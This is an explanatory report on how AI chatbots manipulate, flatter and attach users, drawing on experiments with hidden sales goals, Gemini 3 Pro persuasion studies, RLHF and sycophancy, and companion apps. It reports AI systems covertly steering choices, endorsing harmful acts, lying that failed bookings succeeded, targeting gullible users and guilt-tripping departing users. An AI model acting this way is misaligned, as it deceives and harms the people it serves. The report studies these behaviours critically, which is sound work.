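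The agent with the list also rarely used the harsher tactics on it. In purchases, 30% of its replies linked the hidden target with pleasant feelings, 23% drew attention away from drawbacks and 16% presented drawbacks as benefits. Guilt trips and false urgency each appeared in 3% or fewer. In emotional problems, the share of replies using pleasant feelings rose to 46%. These tactics look like ordinary salesmanship, which the other agent may have used just as much. This explanation is a guess, because the paper gives no count of that agent's tactics.

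With about 40 people in each group, the experiment was also too small to detect a modest difference between the two manipulative agents. Participants' final ratings of the hidden target were higher with the list than without it in purchases (7.6 versus 7.0), but lower in emotional problems (6.6 versus 7.2). Obvious tactics may also have put some people off. When asked for their general impressions of the purchase conversations, 29% of those who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent without it, though this difference could also be due to chance.

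Most participants did not notice the manipulation, or at least did not mention it. Between 76 and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative agent described it as helpful. A chatbot can give useful information about most features of a fitness tracker while misleading the user about one, so the user may reasonably feel well advised. Searching transcripts for obvious tactics could therefore miss much of the harm a hidden aim causes.

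### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind ran a much larger project. In nine studies published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, with separate studies of public policy, finance and health in each country. The company had already released some of the results in the model card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro.

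Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third then turned over the one-sided information cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. In half of those conversations the model had been told to use manipulative cues, and in the other half it had been given only a covert goal.

In finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one with fewer risks. In the policy studies, they gave their opinion on a proposal of national interest. Participants who initially disagreed with the cards or the model counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who already agreed or were neutral counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance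 to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

Akbulut and colleagues then gave participants chances to act on their views, sometimes at the cost of part of a bonus. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
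| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money for a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked a bonus on the chosen funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
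| Health: agreed to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect in finance. The odds of flipping were 3.44 times as high with the model told to use manipulative cues as with the cards, and 3.05 times as high with the goal-only model. In policy, they were 2.10 and 1.83 times as high. Actions changed much less than beliefs. Conversations made people more likely to sign a petition and to stake their bonus, but the differences in donations and requests for a financial adviser could be due to chance.

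The health results were weak and mixed. The model told to use manipulative cues reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the goal-only model was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference, and neither had a clear effect on what people did. This is partly because the cards worked unusually well. They were reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the financial analysts' comments and search summaries on the other cards. Participants also rated the goal-only model's knowledge at only 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

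The health results might have looked more like those for finance if the cards had been less engaging or the model more engaging, so they don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Indian participants also differed from British and American ones on most measures, which a company testing its chatbot only on Americans would have missed. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act, even though their existing views were less likely to strengthen.

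### More manipulative cues, but not reliably more success

Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning other groups, and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The second figure matters more for ordinary deployment because it means a company's model could sometimes manipulate people without the company telling it to.

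The exact percentages depend on an imperfect judge. It was 95% accurate on clear examples that experts labelled, but only 57% accurate on hard cases that two people labelled. However, the same judge rated both versions of the model, so the large difference between them is probably real.

In policy, using cues more than three times as often made the model little more persuasive. It flipped the views of 49% of people instead of 46% and strengthened the views of 56% instead of 55%, and either difference could easily be due to chance. Sabour and colleagues found a similar result when they gave their chatbot a list of tactics. In finance and health, however, the instruction to use cues had a detectable effect on three of the four measures of belief. The researchers had checked the judge's accuracy only on policy, so it did not rate those conversations. The effect may have come from the cues or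 from some other difference between the prompts. The evidence that frequent cues do not reliably predict success is therefore strongest in policy.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were correlated with changes of mind. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user were associated with more. These are only correlations, and because they examined so many, some would be significant by chance. A model may also appeal to fear and guilt when a person is already resisting, which would make these appeals seem ineffective even if they were slightly persuasive.

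### A change of mind is not always a harm

The efficacy figures count any change in the intended direction, whether or not it harmed the person. The finance chatbot argued for the steady fund with some people and the risky fund with others, and neither fund is wrong for everyone. A 25-year-old who moved her imaginary savings into shares after a clear explanation of long-term returns would count as a success for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure *persuasive* efficacy. They also suggest that conversation may simply have helped people understand the technical details better than cards could.

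Staking the bonus is even harder to count as harm. In the British and American studies, a staked bonus of £1 or $1 could double, stay the same or halve. If the three results were equally likely, staking it would return £1.17 or $1.17 on average, so a chatbot that persuaded someone to do so may have helped them.

An ethical experiment can't cause serious losses, so the researchers used small changes as a proxy for harm, well short of the "significant harm" threshold in European law. This is a sensible way to test a model before release, but Sabour and colleagues asked a different question. They judged participants' choices against the imaginary user's own needs, and many participants chose wrongly. The odds ratios of 3.44 for finance and 5.24 don't show that one chatbot was less dangerous than the other, because the outcomes and comparison groups were different.

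### When the hidden aim is a sale

A company is more likely to want to sell its customers something than to make them blame themselves for a quarrel. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an ebook that they would receive. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored books, without telling participants.

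With the search engine, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, and with the persuasive chatbot 61.2% did. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing without regard to sponsorship would have picked one about 20% of the time. The chatbot's rate was about three times that, while search placement hardly steered anyone in this study. Real search engines can be much more aggressive, so they may steer people more than this one did.

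Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of participants detected the promotion. People can learn from a label that a seller paid for a book's prominence, but not which of the chatbot's reasons they would have heard without the payment. If the chatbot recommends a sponsored novel as perfect for someone who loves slow mysteries, a reader who sees the label still can't judge how much to discount the recommendation without asking about the other mysteries in the catalogue.

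Because sponsorship was random, sponsored books were presumably no worse than the others on average. So the experiment shows more clearly that people lost control over their choice than that they lost money or enjoyment. In a real market, though, the seller with the largest margin can often pay the most for promotion, and sometimes the margin is large because the product is poor value. Pharmacies do not need to pay a chatbot to recommend the cheap generic that Maria asked about.

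Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, use an economic model that helps to explain when this kind of steering makes customers worse off. In the model, a platform uses AI to learn how "glossy" products are, meaning how much better they look than they are. If the gloss wears off quickly, consumers benefit from the platform's use of AI. If it lasts, the platform can profit by steering them to glossy, low-quality products, and a larger range of products gives it more of these to offer. For example, a dull novel loses its gloss within a chapter or two, but a supplement for inflammation may keep its gloss for years because the buyer never learns how she would have felt without it. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that ebooks are among the safer products, for customers, that a chatbot could sell.

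### Advertising in ChatGPT

Before 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people which products to buy. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, the company announced that it would test advertising with adults in the United States. It said the ads would appear below answers with a clear label and would not influence the answers. During the test, it would not show ads to people it believed to be under 18 or alongside sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

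ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that on 21 October 2026 OpenAI extended advertising to a total of 89 countries and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Ads appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Revenue had already reached an annual rate of $1 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites PYMNTS's own research that ChatGPT's share of consumer product research rose from 2% to 30% in two years, which helps explain why advertisers came.

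In October, OpenAI also announced picture ads that would appear beside images ChatGPT generates. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) reports the company's assurance that these ads will be labelled and will not affect answers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes controls meant to keep ads away from sensitive conversations and from people who seem emotionally vulnerable. It also lists new links with measurement firms, which let advertisers see whether an ad led to a purchase.

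If OpenAI keeps to its rules, an ad in ChatGPT is much less troubling than the chatbot that sold ebooks. Under those rules, the user gets an answer written without regard to the sponsor, followed by a recognisable ad. Ebook buyers got the recommendation and the sales pitch in the same sentence. The 61.2% figure is not an estimate of what ads in ChatGPT do.

But these are the company's own statements, and a user can't verify them from one conversation. An outside tester would have to ask the same shopping questions many times from accounts with and without ads, and check whether advertisers' products came up more often in the accounts with ads. Measuring sales also creates a temptation to reward the model in training for replies that led to purchases, though the reports contain no claim that OpenAI does this.

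Answers and ads may also become harder to separate. CNA reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September. In October OpenAI said it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach consumers. A conversation with a sponsored agent is itself an ad. The sponsor's aim need not be hidden, and knowing that they are talking to a business probably protects people better than a small label on one item in a list. Still, the ebook experiments give some reason to doubt that disclosure alone will be enough.

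Rules for advertising in ChatGPT also do not cover a retailer that builds its own shopping assistant on someone else's model. The pharmacy in Maria's case does not need an ad, because it can write its preference for the branded tablet into the system prompt.

### What small, invented choices can show

All these experiments show that instructions hidden from a user can change what the user prefers, and random assignment makes this hard to dispute. They do not show how often companies give such instructions, and it is less clear how large the effects would be outside a study.

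The experiments probably exaggerate how easily an AI can steer people. Sabour and colleagues removed brand names from the products and had people choose for an imaginary user, so participants had little knowledge to use and nothing to lose. In the policy studies of Gemini, people could not leave the browser window, so that they would not discover that the non-profits were fictitious. A real buyer of a weight-loss drug could search for its name, read complaints or ask a pharmacist. People who know they are helping with research may also trust the chatbot more than they would trust a shop's chatbot.

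The results of the Gemini studies support this worry. In finance, the model told to use manipulative cues multiplied the odds that people would flip an imaginary allocation by 3.44, but the odds that they would stake a real bonus by only 1.52. It had no clear effect on whether people gave up money for a political donation or a supplement. It seems much easier to persuade people to move a slider than to pay even a tiny sum. The ebook result points the other way, since people chose something they would keep, but they were getting a book anyway and only had to choose which one.

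The experiments could also understate the danger for other reasons. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness because manipulation might harm them. The conversations were short, and participants had no earlier relationship with the chatbot that might have led them to stop checking its advice. High stakes do not always make people more careful, since a person frightened by a diagnosis or short of money may be more inclined to rely on whoever sounds confident.

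A retailer could resolve some of this uncertainty with an experiment on its own customers. It could randomly vary whether its shopping assistant has access to the profit on each product, while forbidding false claims in both cases, then compare what customers bought, what they returned and whether they were still satisfied six months later. Returns would undercount bad purchases, because customers who never realise that a product was poor value have no reason to send it back.

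## Why do AI systems flatter people, and what does flattery do to judgement?

A chatbot can give bad advice even when no retailer has given it hidden instructions and nobody profits. Suppose Maria tells it that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because she feels fine, and it congratulates her on listening to her body. This is sycophancy, or unwarranted agreement and flattery. The usual explanation is that people rate such replies highly and developers train models on those ratings. Recent evidence suggests that this is only part of the cause.

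### How preference training works

Once a model can predict text, the developer trains it on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes next, often in a form called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r that predicts the raters' choices. The standard assumption is:

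P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns a difference in reward scores into a probability. If two replies have the same score, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that congratulates Maria to one that tells her to ring her doctor. The odds are 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405.

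The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. A chatbot that pursued the score alone might drift into odd text that happens to please the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance between the new model and the old one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this objective. With two possible replies, its best solution is:

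new odds of flattering = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

If β is 0.1, the exponent is 4.05 and the odds of flattery grow about 58-fold. A model that started out flattering in 50% of its replies would end at about 98%, and one that started at 10% would end at 87%. With a much stronger penalty, a β of 1, the first model would end at 60%, the same rate at which the raters preferred flattery.

When the penalty is weak, a modest majority of raters is therefore enough to make the model's behaviour nearly uniform, and the 40% who preferred the honest reply have almost no influence on it. The effect is equally strong in the other direction, so if 60% had preferred the honest reply, the model that began at 50:50 would flatter less than 2% of the time.

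This idealised example assumes that only two replies are possible, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the best solution. Real developers also reward accuracy and safety, and may stop training well before that point. The example shows why a small preference for flattery could have a large effect, but the 98% is not a forecast for any product.

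### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tests for such a preference in real data. The researchers first tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a poem more if the user claimed to have written it. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error even though they could name the right one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied that the answer didn't seem right. GPT-4 was the least affected when users suggested a wrong answer.

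The team then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies that human raters had already compared, using 23 features such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. From these labels, a statistical model correctly predicted the raters' choice in 71% of pairs it had not seen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice, though raters also tended to favour the more truthful reply.

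No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but in the worked example a preference of 56% would be enough to raise the model's rate of flattery from 50% to 92%.

However, raters do not always prefer flattery. Sharma and colleagues wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used for Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still came out ahead 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters had no internet access and were judging someone else's mistake. A person who holds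 the misconception may well rate a reply that endorses it more favourably.

The reward model scored truthful replies higher in some cases and flattering ones higher in others, and optimising for its scores had correspondingly mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy fell when the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, but two kinds rose during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages had probably contributed.

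### Flattery before preference training

Nobody could measure that contribution well until developers began to publish copies of a model from each stage of its training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three families of small open models published this way. In the first test, a user objected to correct answers about mathematics or medicine, and the score was how often the model abandoned them. In the second, the user described their opinions and asked which of two positions the model supported; a neutral model would score 50%. The third covered personal advice and averaged several measures, including how often the model validated the user's feelings and accepted the user's framing of the problem.

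| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
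| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Flattering advice had already jumped sharply by the end of fine-tuning. The biggest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. That kind of training would not be expected to teach agreement with people's politics.

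Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models associated with agreeing. Strengthening the pattern made two of the models much more flattering but had little effect on OLMo 3. They also measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the pattern. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. Within the preference data, the preferred replies still activated the pattern more than the rejected ones. The preferences therefore seem to encourage flattery, but in these models their effect was small compared with that of earlier training.

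These findings are good evidence about when small models become sycophantic, but weaker evidence about where the sycophancy ultimately comes from. Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning text, so a small model that imitates a flattering one may indirectly learn to give the answers raters prefer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence, because the large developers do not publish their methods.

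Sycophancy may also be more than one behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that a model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs the lead its original answer had. One model may therefore change its answers less often than another only because it was more certain at the start. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions, and measured each model's initial certainty separately from how far suggestions moved it.

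Every model trained only to predict text gave weight to a claim included in the question, and more if the claim came from a professor than from someone described as usually wrong. This is sensible up to a point, since professors are more often right. But when the user only replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models largely kept their answers, while every model with further training dropped correct answers more often. If the user named another option, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they had been confident in about as readily as ones they had been unsure of, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

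The two studies seem to disagree about models trained only on text prediction. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, these models abandoned many correct answers. But the objections in those tests later included reasons and citations, and the models had to answer in free text although they had not yet learned to hold a conversation. Yao and colleagues test more cleanly whether models give in to mere disapproval, because their plain objection contains no reason to change an answer.

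### When users do the rating

A hired rater usually judges replies written for somebody else, and the model has no information about the rater. A company can instead train the model on the free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users, but then the model can learn which kinds of people reward which kinds of reply.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this possibility with users simulated by another model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that almost always behaved well, and repeatedly trained it on the ratings its conversations received. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful desire, such as to take drugs again, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them. In another, a booking failed without the user seeing the error, and the user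 tended to give the chatbot a bad rating if it admitted the failure.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Not everyone would realistically reward such behaviour, so the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from character descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or overdependent. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also targeted these users in a version where the descriptions did not reveal that they were gullible.

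Standard tests for sycophancy mostly failed to detect the change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before training. A model that flatters only a few recognisable people will appear honest in a test that includes none of them. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them.

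When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified its harmful encouragement as good for the user. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. The model's behaviour also changed depending on the user, which is better evidence, at least under Carroll and colleagues' minimal notion of intent.

The study's main weakness is that it simulated its users. Real people leave ratings rarely and for many reasons, and a signal from 2% of them might be too faint to learn from. Williams and colleagues reply, correctly, that the incentive exists as long as a company has some susceptible users. But as the first section explained, a model won't necessarily learn to respond to that incentive in training.

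### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar reward signal contributed to a failure in a real product, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

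The update combined several changes, including one to how ChatGPT used memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment without published experiments, so it can't establish how much each change contributed. It fits the worked example, in which the outcome depends on the balance of everything a developer rewards.

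Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It now says this was the wrong decision. User approval had become part of the training and was also part of the test, so the test was poorly suited to revealing flattery that users enjoyed.

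OpenAI had already instructed its models, in written guidelines, not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model with goals so different from those the company wanted. After withdrawing the model, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason for delay.

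People noticed this failure within days because the flattery was obvious and widespread. If the update had flattered only a small group of susceptible users, as in the simulations, the company's averages might have looked normal for much longer.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known measurements of flattery in personal advice come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

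The Decoder describes one of the Reddit posts, from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The headline result is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. For the requests for advice, the corresponding figure is 48%, and the human rate is 39%. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at about 58%, while an increase of 48 percentage points would put them at 87%. The paper labels each model's result with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.

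On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The figure for people was 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. For harmful acts such as lying and forgery, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. The median model gave such a reply to 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so outright endorsements probably made up about a tenth of all its replies.

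Reddit is also an odd standard for human judgement, because its voters may reward bluntness, and a friend asked for advice would often be kinder. Cheng and colleagues got similar results using the judgements of paid online workers, which partly answers the objection. However, they acknowledge that their standard reflects particular social norms.

Researchers can test for sycophancy without a human standard by comparing a model's own answers with each other. One test described by Yang and colleagues retells a dispute from the other party's side and checks whether the model clears both people of blame. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) vary which way the user's wording leans and measure how much the model's agreement shifts with it. They found more sycophancy in six models when the user's wording expressed more certainty. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately,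 but sometimes increased it.

Although these measurements are recent, many of the models tested are older. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o as its leading model, and the open models tested stage by stage are far smaller than commercial ones. None of these studies covers the flagship models released since August 2026. The studies establish that sycophancy has been common across developers and training methods, but not how much remains in the newest products.

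### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers designed one version of the chatbot to take the user's side about as often as commercial models do. Their 2025 preprint covers only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 participants.

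The table shows the estimated effect of receiving a flattering reply instead of a critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
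| Rated the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trusted the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trusted the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew much more about what had happened and had already formed a view. Even so, after one conversation, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than people who talked to the critical one.

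People trusted a reply less when told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but this did not weaken the reply's effect on their judgement. Disclosure also had little effect on buyers of sponsored ebooks. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, and in the experiment that varied the stated source, flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. This may explain the effect, since it is easier to feel innocent when nobody mentions the person you hurt, but the researchers did not test that explanation separately.

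### Did flattery make people's judgement worse?

All three experiments compared approval with criticism, so they cannot show which of the two changed people's minds. Critical replies may have made some participants more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice. Cheng and colleagues considered adding neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. A group that received no advice would have avoided this problem.

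It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would have misled them. The live chat shows that a chatbot can change how people see their own quarrels, but not that the critical version brought them closer to the truth. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point, at least for readers who accept Reddit's verdict. The flattering chatbot is still a problem in both cases. If it would have approved of either side, its approval is no evidence of who was right, yet people trusted it more.

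A chatbot can be kind without endorsing what a person did. Defenders of agreeable chatbots can argue that warmth helps, since someone who is ashamed or frightened may not listen to a cold correction, and a kind reply might be the only one that gets them to ring a doctor. In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether the replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends, but whether the reply took their side affected both.

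Developers may find it harder to separate warmth from flattery. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title states that training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. If so, a company that only wants its chatbot to sound friendlier may also make it less likely to tell Maria that stopping her tablets was a mistake.

The experiments mostly measured intentions, and people do not always do what they intend. In the studies of Gemini 3 Pro, conversations changed people's stated preferences much more than their willingness to give up money. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour when they had participants write to the friend or relative they had quarrelled with. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The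 difference is large, but the analysis was exploratory, and it is easier to apologise in a letter written for a study than in one that will be sent. Nobody checked whether the participants later made up with that person.

The claim in the paper's title that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence" goes further than the evidence. The researchers asked people whether they would return for similar advice, but people also return to a good doctor, and a single conversation cannot show over-reliance or emotional dependence. The result does give developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery, because people who received it liked the product more and had no obvious way to tell that it would have agreed with almost anyone.

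## How do chatbots create attachment, and when does it become dependence?

People are more willing to return to a chatbot that flatters them, but emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop. To study it, researchers have to follow the same people over time and find out whether they become attached, whether the attachment helps them, and what it displaces.

Many people already use AI for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, selected to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users chose general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT (68%), and few used apps designed for companionship (5%). People can therefore use a chatbot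 as a companion even if the company didn't design it for that purpose.

### What invites attachment, and what rewards it

A chatbot is available at any hour and, as PsyPost points out, it doesn't get tired, distracted or annoyed. Someone worrying about a diagnosis at three in the morning may not want to wake a friend, but can open an app.

Besides being conveniently available, a chatbot can have features that make it seem like a person. Kirk and colleagues describe a chatbot as relationship-seeking when it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, gradually discloses things about itself and shows an interest in the user. When one person confides in another, the other tends to confide in return. A chatbot that mentions having had a difficult morning may prompt the user to confide in the same way, even though the experience is invented.

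The evidence that memory and voice create attachment is weaker. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that received summaries of earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without summaries. Yet memory had little effect on how much they liked the chatbot or how attached they became, and moved their view of it only 3 points from "tool" towards "friend". One reason may be that friendliness gives an impression of memory. Among people whose chatbot received no summaries, those with a relationship-seeking version thought it remembered more. These results cover one month, and memory might matter much more after a year, when users would have a great deal to explain again if they switched chatbots.

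Companies have financial reasons to encourage attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes how six popular companion apps make money. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, sold paid extras. Advertising brings in more money the longer people stay on an app. Subscribers who pay a flat fee don't bring in more by chatting longer, and each extra message uses computing power that the company pays for, but they are less likely to cancel if they would miss their companion.

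### What happens when the user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companion apps. Among the longest conversations, more than half included one. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply before they do.

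For each of the six apps, the researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers assessed each reply. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

The headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract also refers to "1,200 real farewells", but these came from simulated new users of real apps. Someone who had used Replika for two years might get a different reply.

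The audit doesn't establish that the companies designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that its users create them. Some characters may therefore be possessive because a user wrote them that way, or because the model was imitating fiction. De Freitas and colleagues cite Flourish as evidence that a company's purpose affects how its app behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app. It is better evidence that a companion can let people leave without making them feel guilty.

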